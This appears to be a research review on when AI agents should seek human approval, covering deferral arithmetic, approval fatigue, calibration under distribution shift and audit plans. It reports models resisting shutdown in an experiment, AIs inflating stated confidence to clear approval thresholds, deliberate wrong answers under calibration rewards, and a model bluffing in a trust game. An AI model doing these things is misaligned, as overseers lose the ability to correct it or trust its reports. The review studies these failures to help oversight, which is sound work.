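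In the +10/−40 example, the AI was also 90% sure, but it tolerated an error rate of 31%. This is because a bad booking loses only 5 on average while a good one gains 45, so mistakenly refusing a booking does much more harm than mistakenly approving one. Confidence alone therefore doesn't determine whether an AI will ask.

Neth also distinguishes asking for information from handing over the decision. An AI that only asks may still act against the answer. Suppose the judge who errs 20% of the time says no to the +10/−40 action. An AI that initially put the probability that the action is good at 0.9 lowers it to 0.69. The action's expected value is then −5.4, so the AI stops. An AI that started at 0.99 lowers its probability only to 0.96 and still expects a gain of 8.1, so it would go ahead despite the refusal.

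This calculation also bears on a dispute about shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves that AI agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) replies that a shutdown request is itself evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about human preferences may change its mind when it hears one. This reply works for the AI that started at 0.9 but not for the one that started at 0.99, though a stronger warning, or one from a more reliable person, might persuade the second AI too.

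Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on whether models comply with shutdown in practice. When a command was about to shut the models down during a series of maths problems, the three most capable, all from 2025, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions may have caused much of it. The task also put nothing at risk of serious harm.

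#### When each side knows something different

Even a perfectly rational human may not be worth asking every time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code to delete some files. Only the AI knows whether the code suits the old or the new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

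| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks without saying which code it has, the human should approve only on the new system, and the average is 1. If the AI runs the old code at once and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75. The old code does little harm on the wrong system, so the AI can safely run it without asking.

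Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can make every decision with no loss of value. An organisation should therefore check whether people had the information the AI had before concluding that they are too inaccurate to decide. Partial disclosure can backfire, though, because in some cases the best policy is then for the AI to ask the human less often.

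#### Requiring approval anyway

None of these results is a reason to let the AI decide when approval is necessary. If an organisation wants a decision to stay with people, a permission system that the AI can't override is safer.

Whether requiring human approval is worthwhile depends on whether the AI's confidence is justified. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 40 if it is bad, and the human judge errs 20% of the time. If the action really is good with probability 0.99, asking the judge loses 1.66 per action on average compared with acting without approval. If the true probability is 0.9, asking gains 1.4. If these are the only two possibilities, compulsory approval is worthwhile unless the organisation is more than about 46% sure that the AI's higher figure is correct.

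### Long tasks and irreversible steps

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so an organisation has to choose which of them need a person's approval. Asking for approval is usually most useful just before an irreversible action.

Suppose someone can reverse the bad outcome in the example, so that the loss is 2 instead of 40. Acting at once is then worth 8.8, while asking the judge who errs 20% of the time is worth 7.16. A perfect judge would add only 0.2. This assumes that someone notices the mistake in time to reverse it.

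*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting some. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal before they start, since a misunderstanding at that point can waste the whole task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes the request "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The agent should ask which one the user means. When a request involves an irreversible action with serious consequences, the agent passes if it asks for confirmation, refuses, or completes only the safe parts.

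An agent's confidence in each step is a poor guide to how the whole task will go, because Lin and colleagues show that confidence can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the task. An agent that is right on 98% of its steps could complete anywhere from 60% to 98% of its 20-step tasks without an error. The figure is 60% if no task has more than one error, about 67% if errors are independent, and 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of tasks.

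Steps that each look harmless can also add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A reviewer who sees only the final request to send a file can't tell whether it breaks that rule. The paper proposes that approval requests show the combined effect of the agent's actions and compare it with the user's original instructions.

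#### Too many questions

Each request for approval may make the reviewer less careful with the next. In the experiment Anthropic describes, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose a reviewer also rejects 3% of good actions. Taking the +10/−40 action at once is worth 5. Asking first is worth 5.41 if the catch rate is 17%, but only 4.93 if it is 5%. An agent that first asks about 50 trivial steps could therefore lower the catch rate so far that the one important question is no longer worth asking.

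An organisation could instead have its agents ask a person only before irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. But Claude classified each action separately, so the classifications could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

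### How often agents ask and users interrupt

As users of coding agents gain experience, they seem to switch from approving each action in advance to watching for problems. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.) Watching for problems works for code edits, which are easy to reverse, but interrupting after an irreversible action is too late.

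Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, behind 35% of stops, was to offer users a choice of approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and several coding agents. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Most of the sessions used Claude Code, so this finding may differ from Anthropic's account mainly in emphasis, since an agent can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely.

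People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests but reject 39% of its plans. Plans may need changing more often, but they also give people more to judge. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how closely people supervise coding agents, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.

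### What written policies require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, generally puts safety first when Claude's aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, and it comes first because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The constitution doesn't set an error rate above which Claude may stop listening to people. In the +10/−40 case, Claude could act alone if the people in charge had left the decision to it. If they had required approval, it would have to wait for an answer and accept a refusal, even if it were 99% sure the action was good.

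Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. If the +10/−40 action needed approval and no reviewer were available, the model would have to leave the action undone and give up an expected gain of 5. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

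Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring or credit decisions. Their design must let people oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output and stopping the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the AI. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

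The article generally doesn't require a person to approve every decision. If the +10/−40 action came from a high-risk system and someone could reverse it, the power to step in afterwards might be enough. If the loss of 40 were permanent, stepping in afterwards would be useless, so the organisation would probably need approval beforehand or a delay long enough for someone to intervene. It would be hard to call the approval effective oversight if the reviewer approved nearly everything.

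## Testing the policy when the cases change

An organisation fits its deferral policy to past cases that a particular model and particular people judged. The policy can perform worse when later cases differ from those, which is called distribution shift. A new model version or a change in reviewers can do just as much damage. If the policy automates most cases, the organisation may not notice the new errors because nobody reviews those answers.

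The deferral rule compares the human's lead over the AI, h − q, with the cost of asking. The table shows which term goes out of date after each change.

| What changes | AI's chance of being right (q) | Human's chance of being right (h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kinds of case | Changes | Changes, perhaps by a different amount |
| The model | Changes, and the same score may mean something else | Same on each case, if people don't see the AI's work |
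| People's skill or attention | Same | Changes |

A new model also changes which cases fall below the cut-off, so people may do better or worse on the cases they receive even though their skills haven't changed. Testing the policy on new kinds of case requires new verdicts from people as well as new answers from the AI.

Human accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning.

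### Why calibration fails on other cases

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers and rescaled their confidence using images of the same kind. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. The rescaled confidence was well calibrated on undistorted images but became less so as the distortion increased. On advertising data with some of the inputs scrambled, rescaling gave worse probabilities than leaving the scores alone. Most of their classifiers for handwritten digits were also very confident about pictures of letters, for which no available answer was right. Averaging several separately trained networks performed best in most of the tests, though it also got worse as the test data changed more.

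Rescaling fails because it relies on how often the AI was right at each score, which is an average over whatever mix of cases received that score. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence on every case in a batch. It is right on 96% of the routine cases, which make up three-quarters of the batch, and on 72% of the specialist cases, which make up the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. If specialist cases later make up three-quarters of the batch, accuracy at the same score falls to 78%, although the AI is as good as before on each kind of case.

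Shi and colleagues had the same problem when they rescaled scores over all their tasks together. Within individual datasets, the calibration error was 14 to 18 points.

With language models, the error tends to go in a predictable direction. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets and mostly underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

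If an organisation's cases get harder, the AI's confidence will probably fall by less than its accuracy, and more errors will get past the cut-off. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and those that reason before answering adjusted their confidence much better. For every ten points of added difficulty in the lifespan test, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the others.

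Sometimes the scores no longer even rank right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on medical questions. On questions from the US licensing exam, the model was right 72.2% of the time and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions with ten options, its accuracy was 14.8% and the AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance. Five larger and newer models did better on the specialist questions, but the AUROC of their stated confidence was still only 0.41 to 0.61.

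Other results are more encouraging. In *CALIBER* (2026), training models to state their confidence on mathematics problems also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions. A method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the researchers fitted it on some languages and tested it on others. But one variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than the model's unadjusted probabilities on a different set of maths problems. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence probes gave inconsistent results when the researchers moved them between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Nobody seems able to predict which transfers will work, so an organisation has to test its own.

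### When the model or the prompt changes

A new model can be as accurate as the old one but have much less useful confidence scores. On the licensing questions, She and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Plus was right 94.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.87, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 96.0% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.54. Each model answered only 200 questions, so the AUROCs are rough estimates based on 11 and 8 errors. Still, an organisation that switched to the second model for its accuracy could end up with a router that barely works.

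Newer versions aren't always better calibrated either. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 3.7, but its calibration error was 6.3 points, compared with 4.0 for Sonnet 3.7.

A cut-off can stop working when only the prompt changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, fitted a cut-off meant to keep a small model's error rate below 10% on the questions it answered. When they switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate was 20.3%. A more formally worded prompt made almost no difference.

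Small updates to a model may be safer than ones that change how it reasons. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a separate confidence estimator that stayed useful when applied to later training stages of a model, but became less consistent under a training method that changed how the model reasoned.

### What each remedy assumes

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on recent cases with known answers, but this assumes that the next cases will resemble them, and it can't restore a lost ranking. When Salem and colleagues recalibrated for the step-by-step prompt, the error rate fell to 6.7%. But the model answered only 36% of the questions, down from 67%, so someone else would have had to handle the rest.

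An organisation can start with a small number of cases. To be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 10%, it needs at least 29 answers with no errors, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 5%. When Salem and colleagues moved another small model to a new set of science questions, 25 labelled examples were too few to let it answer any of them. With 100 examples it could answer 56%, and with 500 it could answer 70%.

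If right answers for the new cases aren't available yet, the organisation can reweight the old ones. In the example above, specialist cases went from a quarter of the batch to three-quarters, so each old specialist case should get a weight of 3 and each old routine case a weight of 1/3. This gives the correct new accuracy of 78%. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, this method assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the rule that links an input to its right answer doesn't. An online platform that redefines which posts it forbids would break that assumption. The old records must also include every kind of case that now matters, because reweighting can't replace missing kinds.

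Reweighting also did little for the specialist medical questions. The method distinguished them from exam questions but rated them all about equally unfamiliar, and AUROC stayed at 0.50.

An organisation can use conformal methods to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. For each possible cut-off, it counts the errors among past answers with higher scores and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the cut-off that automates the most cases while keeping this limit within its error budget. The guarantee holds however the AI produces its scores, but only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

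Salem and colleagues tested what happens when the cases change. They fitted the cut-off on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. The method should have exceeded its 10% error budget in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 47% with one model and 32% with another. Even without the change, it had exceeded the budget in about 10%. The average error rate for the first model was still 9.9%, so many of the breaches were small. Using a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty eliminated the breaches for both models. Separate cut-offs protect against a new mix of known groups, but not against an unseen group.

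Another version keeps adjusting as results arrive. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), people and an AI together produced sets of possible answers, aiming for a fixed share of the sets to contain the right one. When the researchers changed how the people behaved, the adjusting version stayed close to that share, while the version that didn't adjust moved away from it. An organisation can adjust this way only if it learns the right answers soon after the decisions.

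A detector of unfamiliar inputs could hand over any case that looks unlike past ones. This works only if the detector still works after the cases change and whoever receives the case does better on it than the AI. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* reports that detectors of exceptional cases in recommendation systems had an AUROC of 0.71 on their training data but only about 0.62 after a shift. However, recognising a whole domain can help even when the AI's confidence within it is useless. On the specialist medical questions, letting the model consult medical documents every time raised its accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, and no rule based on its confidence did better.

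When people's accuracy changes, the router needs recent evidence about them. Mou and colleagues built a router that uses how long a person has been working and whether they were right on the last case it sent them. They tested it with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real image labellers. It raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over a router that ignored time. Replaying the labellers' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could be due to chance.

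Most of the gain came from learning each person's usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback on whether they were right lowered performance by at most 0.4 points, but feedback mattered more when their accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending a case to someone whose accuracy has dropped, to find out whether it has recovered. For reviewers new to the router, they point to work by Tailor and colleagues, who train a router on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one.

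### A fall in accuracy that nobody sees

Suppose an AI is right on 96% of the cases above its confidence cut-off, and people would be right on 85% of them, so the organisation automates these cases, of which there are 10,000 a day. Then the cases change, and the AI's accuracy falls to 80%, while people's would be 83%. The AI's confidence scores stay as high as before, so the organisation keeps automating. Errors rise from 400 a day to 2,000, but no one notices because people never see those cases.

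A random audit would reveal the problem in one day. If auditors check a random 2% of cases, regardless of the AI's confidence, they make 200 checks a day. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 points. The 16-point fall is more than five times as large.

A much smaller fall takes far longer to detect, because halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of checks required. A fall from 96% to 95% equals two standard errors only after about 1,900 checks, or nine to ten days. Even then, a test with that threshold would miss the fall about half the time. But after 30 days, the auditors would have found about 300 errors instead of the 240 expected at 96%, which is a clear difference.

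The auditors need either to be more reliable than the ordinary reviewers or to wait for later events to show who was right. Suppose ordinary reviewers did the audit on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes were independent of the AI's. They would agree with the AI on 82% of cases before the change and 70% after it. But agreement would fall by the same amount if the AI were still right on 96% of cases and the reviewers' accuracy had dropped to 72%.

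Discovering that the AI has got worse doesn't show that people should take over. If reviewers also judged the day's 200 audited cases, their three-point lead would have a standard error of nearly four points. Even if the lead is real, it is too small to justify the reviews if each one is as bad as 0.04 of an error. The organisation should first find out where the errors are. Suppose they come mainly from a new kind of case:

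| | Share of cases | AI right | People right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar cases | 60% | 96% | 85% |
| New kind | 40% | 56% | 80% |
| All cases | 100% | 80% | 83% |

Sending every case to people would give 83% accuracy, or 79% after subtracting the cost of the reviews, which is slightly worse than leaving the AI in charge. Sending them only the new kind of case would give 89.6%, or 88% after the cost. A single day's audit would suggest doing this, since about 35 of the 40 errors found would be in the new kind of case.

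A random audit is much worse at finding problems in rare cases. If the new kind made up only 1% of the total, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 points and the auditors would see about two such cases a day. They should also check cases that a detector flags as unfamiliar, and count these separately so they don't distort the overall estimate.

### A test plan

An organisation can look for most of these problems with four routine tests.

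1. Hold out whole domains. Fit the policy on all kinds of case but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each kind. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test like this for a formula that combined human and AI judgements. The formula worked about as well on some new topics as on familiar ones, but the relationship between the human and AI judgements could vary in ways that were hard to anticipate. Shi and colleagues also kept two datasets out of the fitting. With Sonnet, their confidence cut-off gained 1.3 points on one and nothing on the other.
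2. Replay the policy on each new model. Before the model goes live, run it on stored cases with the old cut-off and the exact prompt it will use. Compare how many cases it would automate, and how many of those it gets wrong, with the figures for the old model. Do the same whenever the prompt changes.
3. Measure people without AI at intervals. Give them a random sample that includes cases the AI normally decides, spread over different times of day and including new reviewers. With 200 verdicts and an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error is 2.5 points.
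4. Set in advance the result that returns cases to people. In the example, this could be 17 errors in a day's 200 checks. If the AI were still right on 96% of cases, that many errors would occur by chance about once a year, but after a fall to 80% they would be almost certain. For slower declines, the limit could be 280 errors in 30 days. Once the audit reaches either limit, people take over the kinds of case where the errors are concentrated, provided that recent tests show they do better on them.

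Choosing the numbers beforehand makes it harder for a manager to explain away a bad week. It also forces the organisation to keep enough reviewers to take the cases back.

### When people do worse too

People may not be the safer choice when a case is unfamiliar, which is a reason to measure their accuracy on such cases before relying on them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who score sleep recordings, gives their better handling of unfamiliar cases as a reason to keep them involved. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues on three difficult tasks, in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases. These experiments don't show how well people would have done without the AI.

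Giving the new cases to people who handle them worse than the AI does may also make the system look safer than it is. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

The deferral rule compares only the AI and the ordinary reviewers, and both may do poorly on a new kind of case. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time and the reviewers 55%. If each error counts as a loss of 1, letting the AI decide has an expected loss of 0.40, and asking a reviewer has one of 0.49, including 0.04 for the review. A specialist who is right 90% of the time would be a better choice even if the consultation added 0.20, for a total of 0.30. Giving no answer is better still if the loss from the delay is below 0.30.

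More information may also help, as it did when the model could consult medical documents. While the organisation looks for a better judge, it should have someone reliable establish the right answers for a sample of the new cases so that it can measure both parties again. Until then, it should avoid irreversible actions on such cases, whoever decides them.

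## Checking whether the model gains by misreporting its confidence

A router that uses an AI's stated confidence relies on the AI to report its best estimate. If that report also determines whether the AI may act without a human, the AI may gain by reporting something else. Strategic misreporting means stating a confidence that differs from one's estimate because of the effect the statement will have. It needs different remedies from ordinary overconfidence, so an organisation has to find out which one it is dealing with.

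### Two payments for one report

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the highest expected score when they state their true estimate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) examines what happens when the forecaster also cares about the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if that chance is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. The forecast affects both the score and the chance of a kickback, so the forecaster may gain by exaggerating the chance of rain.

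For an AI, the kickback is any reward for acting without a human. Suppose training scores the AI's confidence with the Brier score, so the penalty is the squared gap between the report and the outcome. If the chance of being right is p and the AI reports r, the expected score is

- −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report doesn't affect the second term, so the best report is p. Now suppose that the chance of approval equals r and that approval is worth 0.2, which adds 0.2r to the expected reward. The total is highest where −2(r − p) + 0.2 = 0, or

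- r = p + 0.1.

Every report is 0.1 too high, up to the maximum of 1. An organisation that noticed this could subtract 0.1 and recover most of the information.

A threshold does more damage. Suppose the AI may act if it reports at least 0.8, and acting adds 0.01 to its score. When its actual confidence p is below 0.8, reporting 0.8 raises its expected accuracy penalty by (0.8 − p)², so it gains by misreporting whenever p is above 0.7. The AI therefore reports 0.8 for cases between 0.7 and 0.8 and reports the rest truthfully. This lowers the effective threshold to 0.7, even though the gain from acting is only a hundredth of the largest possible accuracy penalty. A gain of 0.04 would lower it to 0.6.

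Recalibration can't fully undo this, because a case at 0.71 now gets the same report as one at 0.80. If the cases are evenly spread over that range, the organisation could learn from past records that the AI is right on about 75% of them, but not which ones it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the organisation chose 0.8 because its reviewers are right on 80% of these cases. Letting the AI decide 1,000 of them would then add about 50 errors.

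The two rewards conflict because the AI gains from acting even when the overseer would lose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Kalai and colleagues that avoids this. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4. An AI with a 70% chance of being right would expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 from answering, which is worse than abstaining, so it has no reason to exaggerate its confidence.

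Boutilier proposes cancelling the kickback. The mayor could pay the forecaster an equal amount whenever the ceremony stays in the park, but the mayor would have to know how large the kickback is. A developer who sets the AI's rewards deliberately might know what the AI gains from acting, but this is harder to know when the reward comes from human ratings or from how much people use the product.

A router that chooses among several AIs has the same problem. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that if AIs describe their own quality and the router believes them, work will go to whichever exaggerates most.

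### The credibility trilemma

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that an AI facing an approval threshold can't always have three properties at once. They are helpfulness (taking the most useful action), calibration (reporting the true chance of success) and autonomy (acting without human approval). Suppose the best repair for a software fault has a 70% chance of working and the threshold is 80%. The AI can

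- report 70% and wait for a human, giving up autonomy
- report 80% and go ahead, giving up calibration
- make a smaller repair that is 90% likely to work, giving up helpfulness.

The proof assumes that in some cases the AI's confidence in the most useful action is below the threshold. The impossibility then follows almost immediately, since an AI that honestly reports 70% confidence can't meet an 80% threshold. An overseer who sets a threshold wants the AI to stop sometimes, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

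If the AI knows its chance of success, the overseer doesn't, and the AI always picks the most useful action, then the AI will misreport its confidence whenever the reward for acting exceeds the squared distance between its chance of success and the threshold. Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate component report the confidence and training it only for accuracy. That component would need to know as much about the case as the AI does.

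Their proof uses a strict form of calibration, in which the AI's reported confidence must match its real chance of being right in each case. An AI that reported its average accuracy of 85% on every case would have no calibration error, but it would clear the threshold even on cases where its real chance was 50%. A low calibration error therefore doesn't rule out misreporting.

Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model produced up to 32 answers to each task. They calculated a confidence for each answer from the probabilities the model had given to its own words, then used a formula to select the answer with the best total of Brier score and a bonus for clearing the threshold.

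With no bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the penalty was 41% higher than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of single answers. The main results held for two other small models.

This experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how models behave, because the researchers' formula made every choice and no model learned anything. It also relied on correct answers to compute the score. The researchers had first tried asking the model for its confidence, but it stated 100% for 93% of the chosen answers and 95% for the rest, which was too little variation to analyse.

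### How training can inflate confidence without intent

A model can learn to exaggerate without working out that exaggeration raises its reward, because training strengthens whatever happened to earn more reward. Suppose the true chance on some kind of case is 0.75, the threshold is 0.8 and the prize is again 0.01. The model's reports vary a little around 0.75. Reports of 0.80 and 0.70 each lose 0.0025 in accuracy compared with an honest report, but only the report of 0.80 gains the 0.01 prize. Training therefore makes high reports more common and low ones rarer, so the average drifts upwards.

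Lovén and colleagues prove that this upward push exists at the honest report whenever acting has any value, provided that reports vary symmetrically around the truth over a wide enough range. If the range is too narrow, training may never find the gain from crossing the threshold. A model whose reports stay between 0.74 and 0.76 would not reach a threshold of 0.8 by small steps, because each step short of it lowers the model's score.

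Training can produce overconfidence even without an approval threshold. Developers often train a model against a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. A model trained this way may learn to sound sure because confident answers scored well.

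Rewarding calibration can also encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, a model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence loses nothing, while one that tries its best with an even chance of being right and reports 50% confidence loses 0.25. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can arise on practical datasets. An extra reward of 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive, as long as the Brier penalty isn't weighted too heavily. If the penalty counts double, a model with a 25% chance of being right expects 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = −0.125 from an honest attempt and 0 from a deliberate mistake. An organisation would see accurate confidence scores and send those cases to people, without learning that the AI could have answered some of them.

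Even a well-weighted combination doesn't solve the threshold problem. The accuracy penalty for exaggerating is still the square of the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence, so with a separate reward of 0.01 for acting, the model would again gain by exaggerating whenever its actual confidence is above 0.7 but below the threshold.

### The Confidence Game

An AI that exaggerates its confidence will fail more often than its stated confidence implies, and people may stop trusting it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models whether the risk of losing trust keeps the AI honest.

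In each of two rounds, a user has a task. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an AI that may fail. The AI knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know whether the AI is honest or how often its tasks are easy, and she sees how well it does only if she hires it.

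In the version they tested, a finished task is worth 1, the user's own effort costs 0.5 and the AI's fee is 0.1. The AI succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Delegating is therefore worth 0.75 to the user on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, compared with 0.5 for doing the task herself.

#### Why honesty breaks down

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. In the last round, the AI has no reputation left to protect, so it will give a high report if that gets it hired. In the first round, if the user expected every AI to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since honest AIs also fail on 15% of easy tasks. Bluffing would then not hurt the AI's reputation, so the AI would bluff.

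Reputation does have some effect once the user expects bluffing. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to be strategic or honest, and equally likely to find 20% or 80% of its tasks easy. If strategic AIs always report high confidence, a single failure lowers her estimate of the probability that this AI is honest from 50% to 13%, and she won't hire it again.

Even so, the threat may be too weak to deter bluffing. On a hard task, a bluff earns the first fee for certain and the second only if the AI gets lucky, for an average of 1.15 fees. An honest low report earns nothing now but secures the second fee by convincing the user that the AI is honest. The AI therefore does better by bluffing if both fees count equally. If the first fee counts for less than 85% of the second, the AI bluffs only some of the time. It never stops completely, because the user would then go back to forgiving failures,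 which would make bluffing worthwhile again.

A good reputation can strengthen the AI's incentive to bluff. If the user is 90% sure that the AI is honest and 90% sure that it is capable, a failed bluff lowers her belief in its honesty only to about 75%. She keeps hiring it, so the AI loses nothing by bluffing.

Under-reporting confidence can also benefit the AI, but only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest AIs report high confidence on all their easy tasks, so she would read reports this way only if she believes that most AIs are strategic. The AI then reports low confidence on its easy tasks and high confidence on some of its hard ones.

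#### What a model did

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, in the AI's place. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be due to the model misjudging its ability. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks, where its chance of success was only 15%. It did so on 98% of easy tasks, so it hardly ever under-reported.

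The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the situations where bluffing every time was the only equilibrium, it bluffed 72% of the time. The cause was probably miscalculation, not reluctance to bluff. The model had to state what it expected to earn from each report, and when the two figures differed, it chose the more profitable report 95% of the time. But in situations where the user was certain to accept a high report, it estimated the chance that she would at 68% on average.

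The researchers estimate that this behaviour would make a user who believed the reports lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest AI. Knowing exactly how the AI misreports would let her recover less than a third of that loss, because she can't tell hard tasks from easy ones when the AI gives the same report for both. The estimate assumes that the model would always bluff in the second round, which the experiment didn't include.

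They then gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it the odds. It answered each question twice, once in a plain prompt and once as part of the game.

| | Plain question | In the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
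| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers, not higher confidence. The researchers tried three changes to the game prompt, and accuracy still dropped with each. The fall in the fourth row is better evidence that the game affected the confidence reports. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, which made them much less useful for identifying doubtful answers.

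On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. Some of those reports would have risen anyway, because the researchers chose questions with a low first report, and a second report on such questions tends to be higher even if nothing else changes.

#### How much weight this evidence can bear

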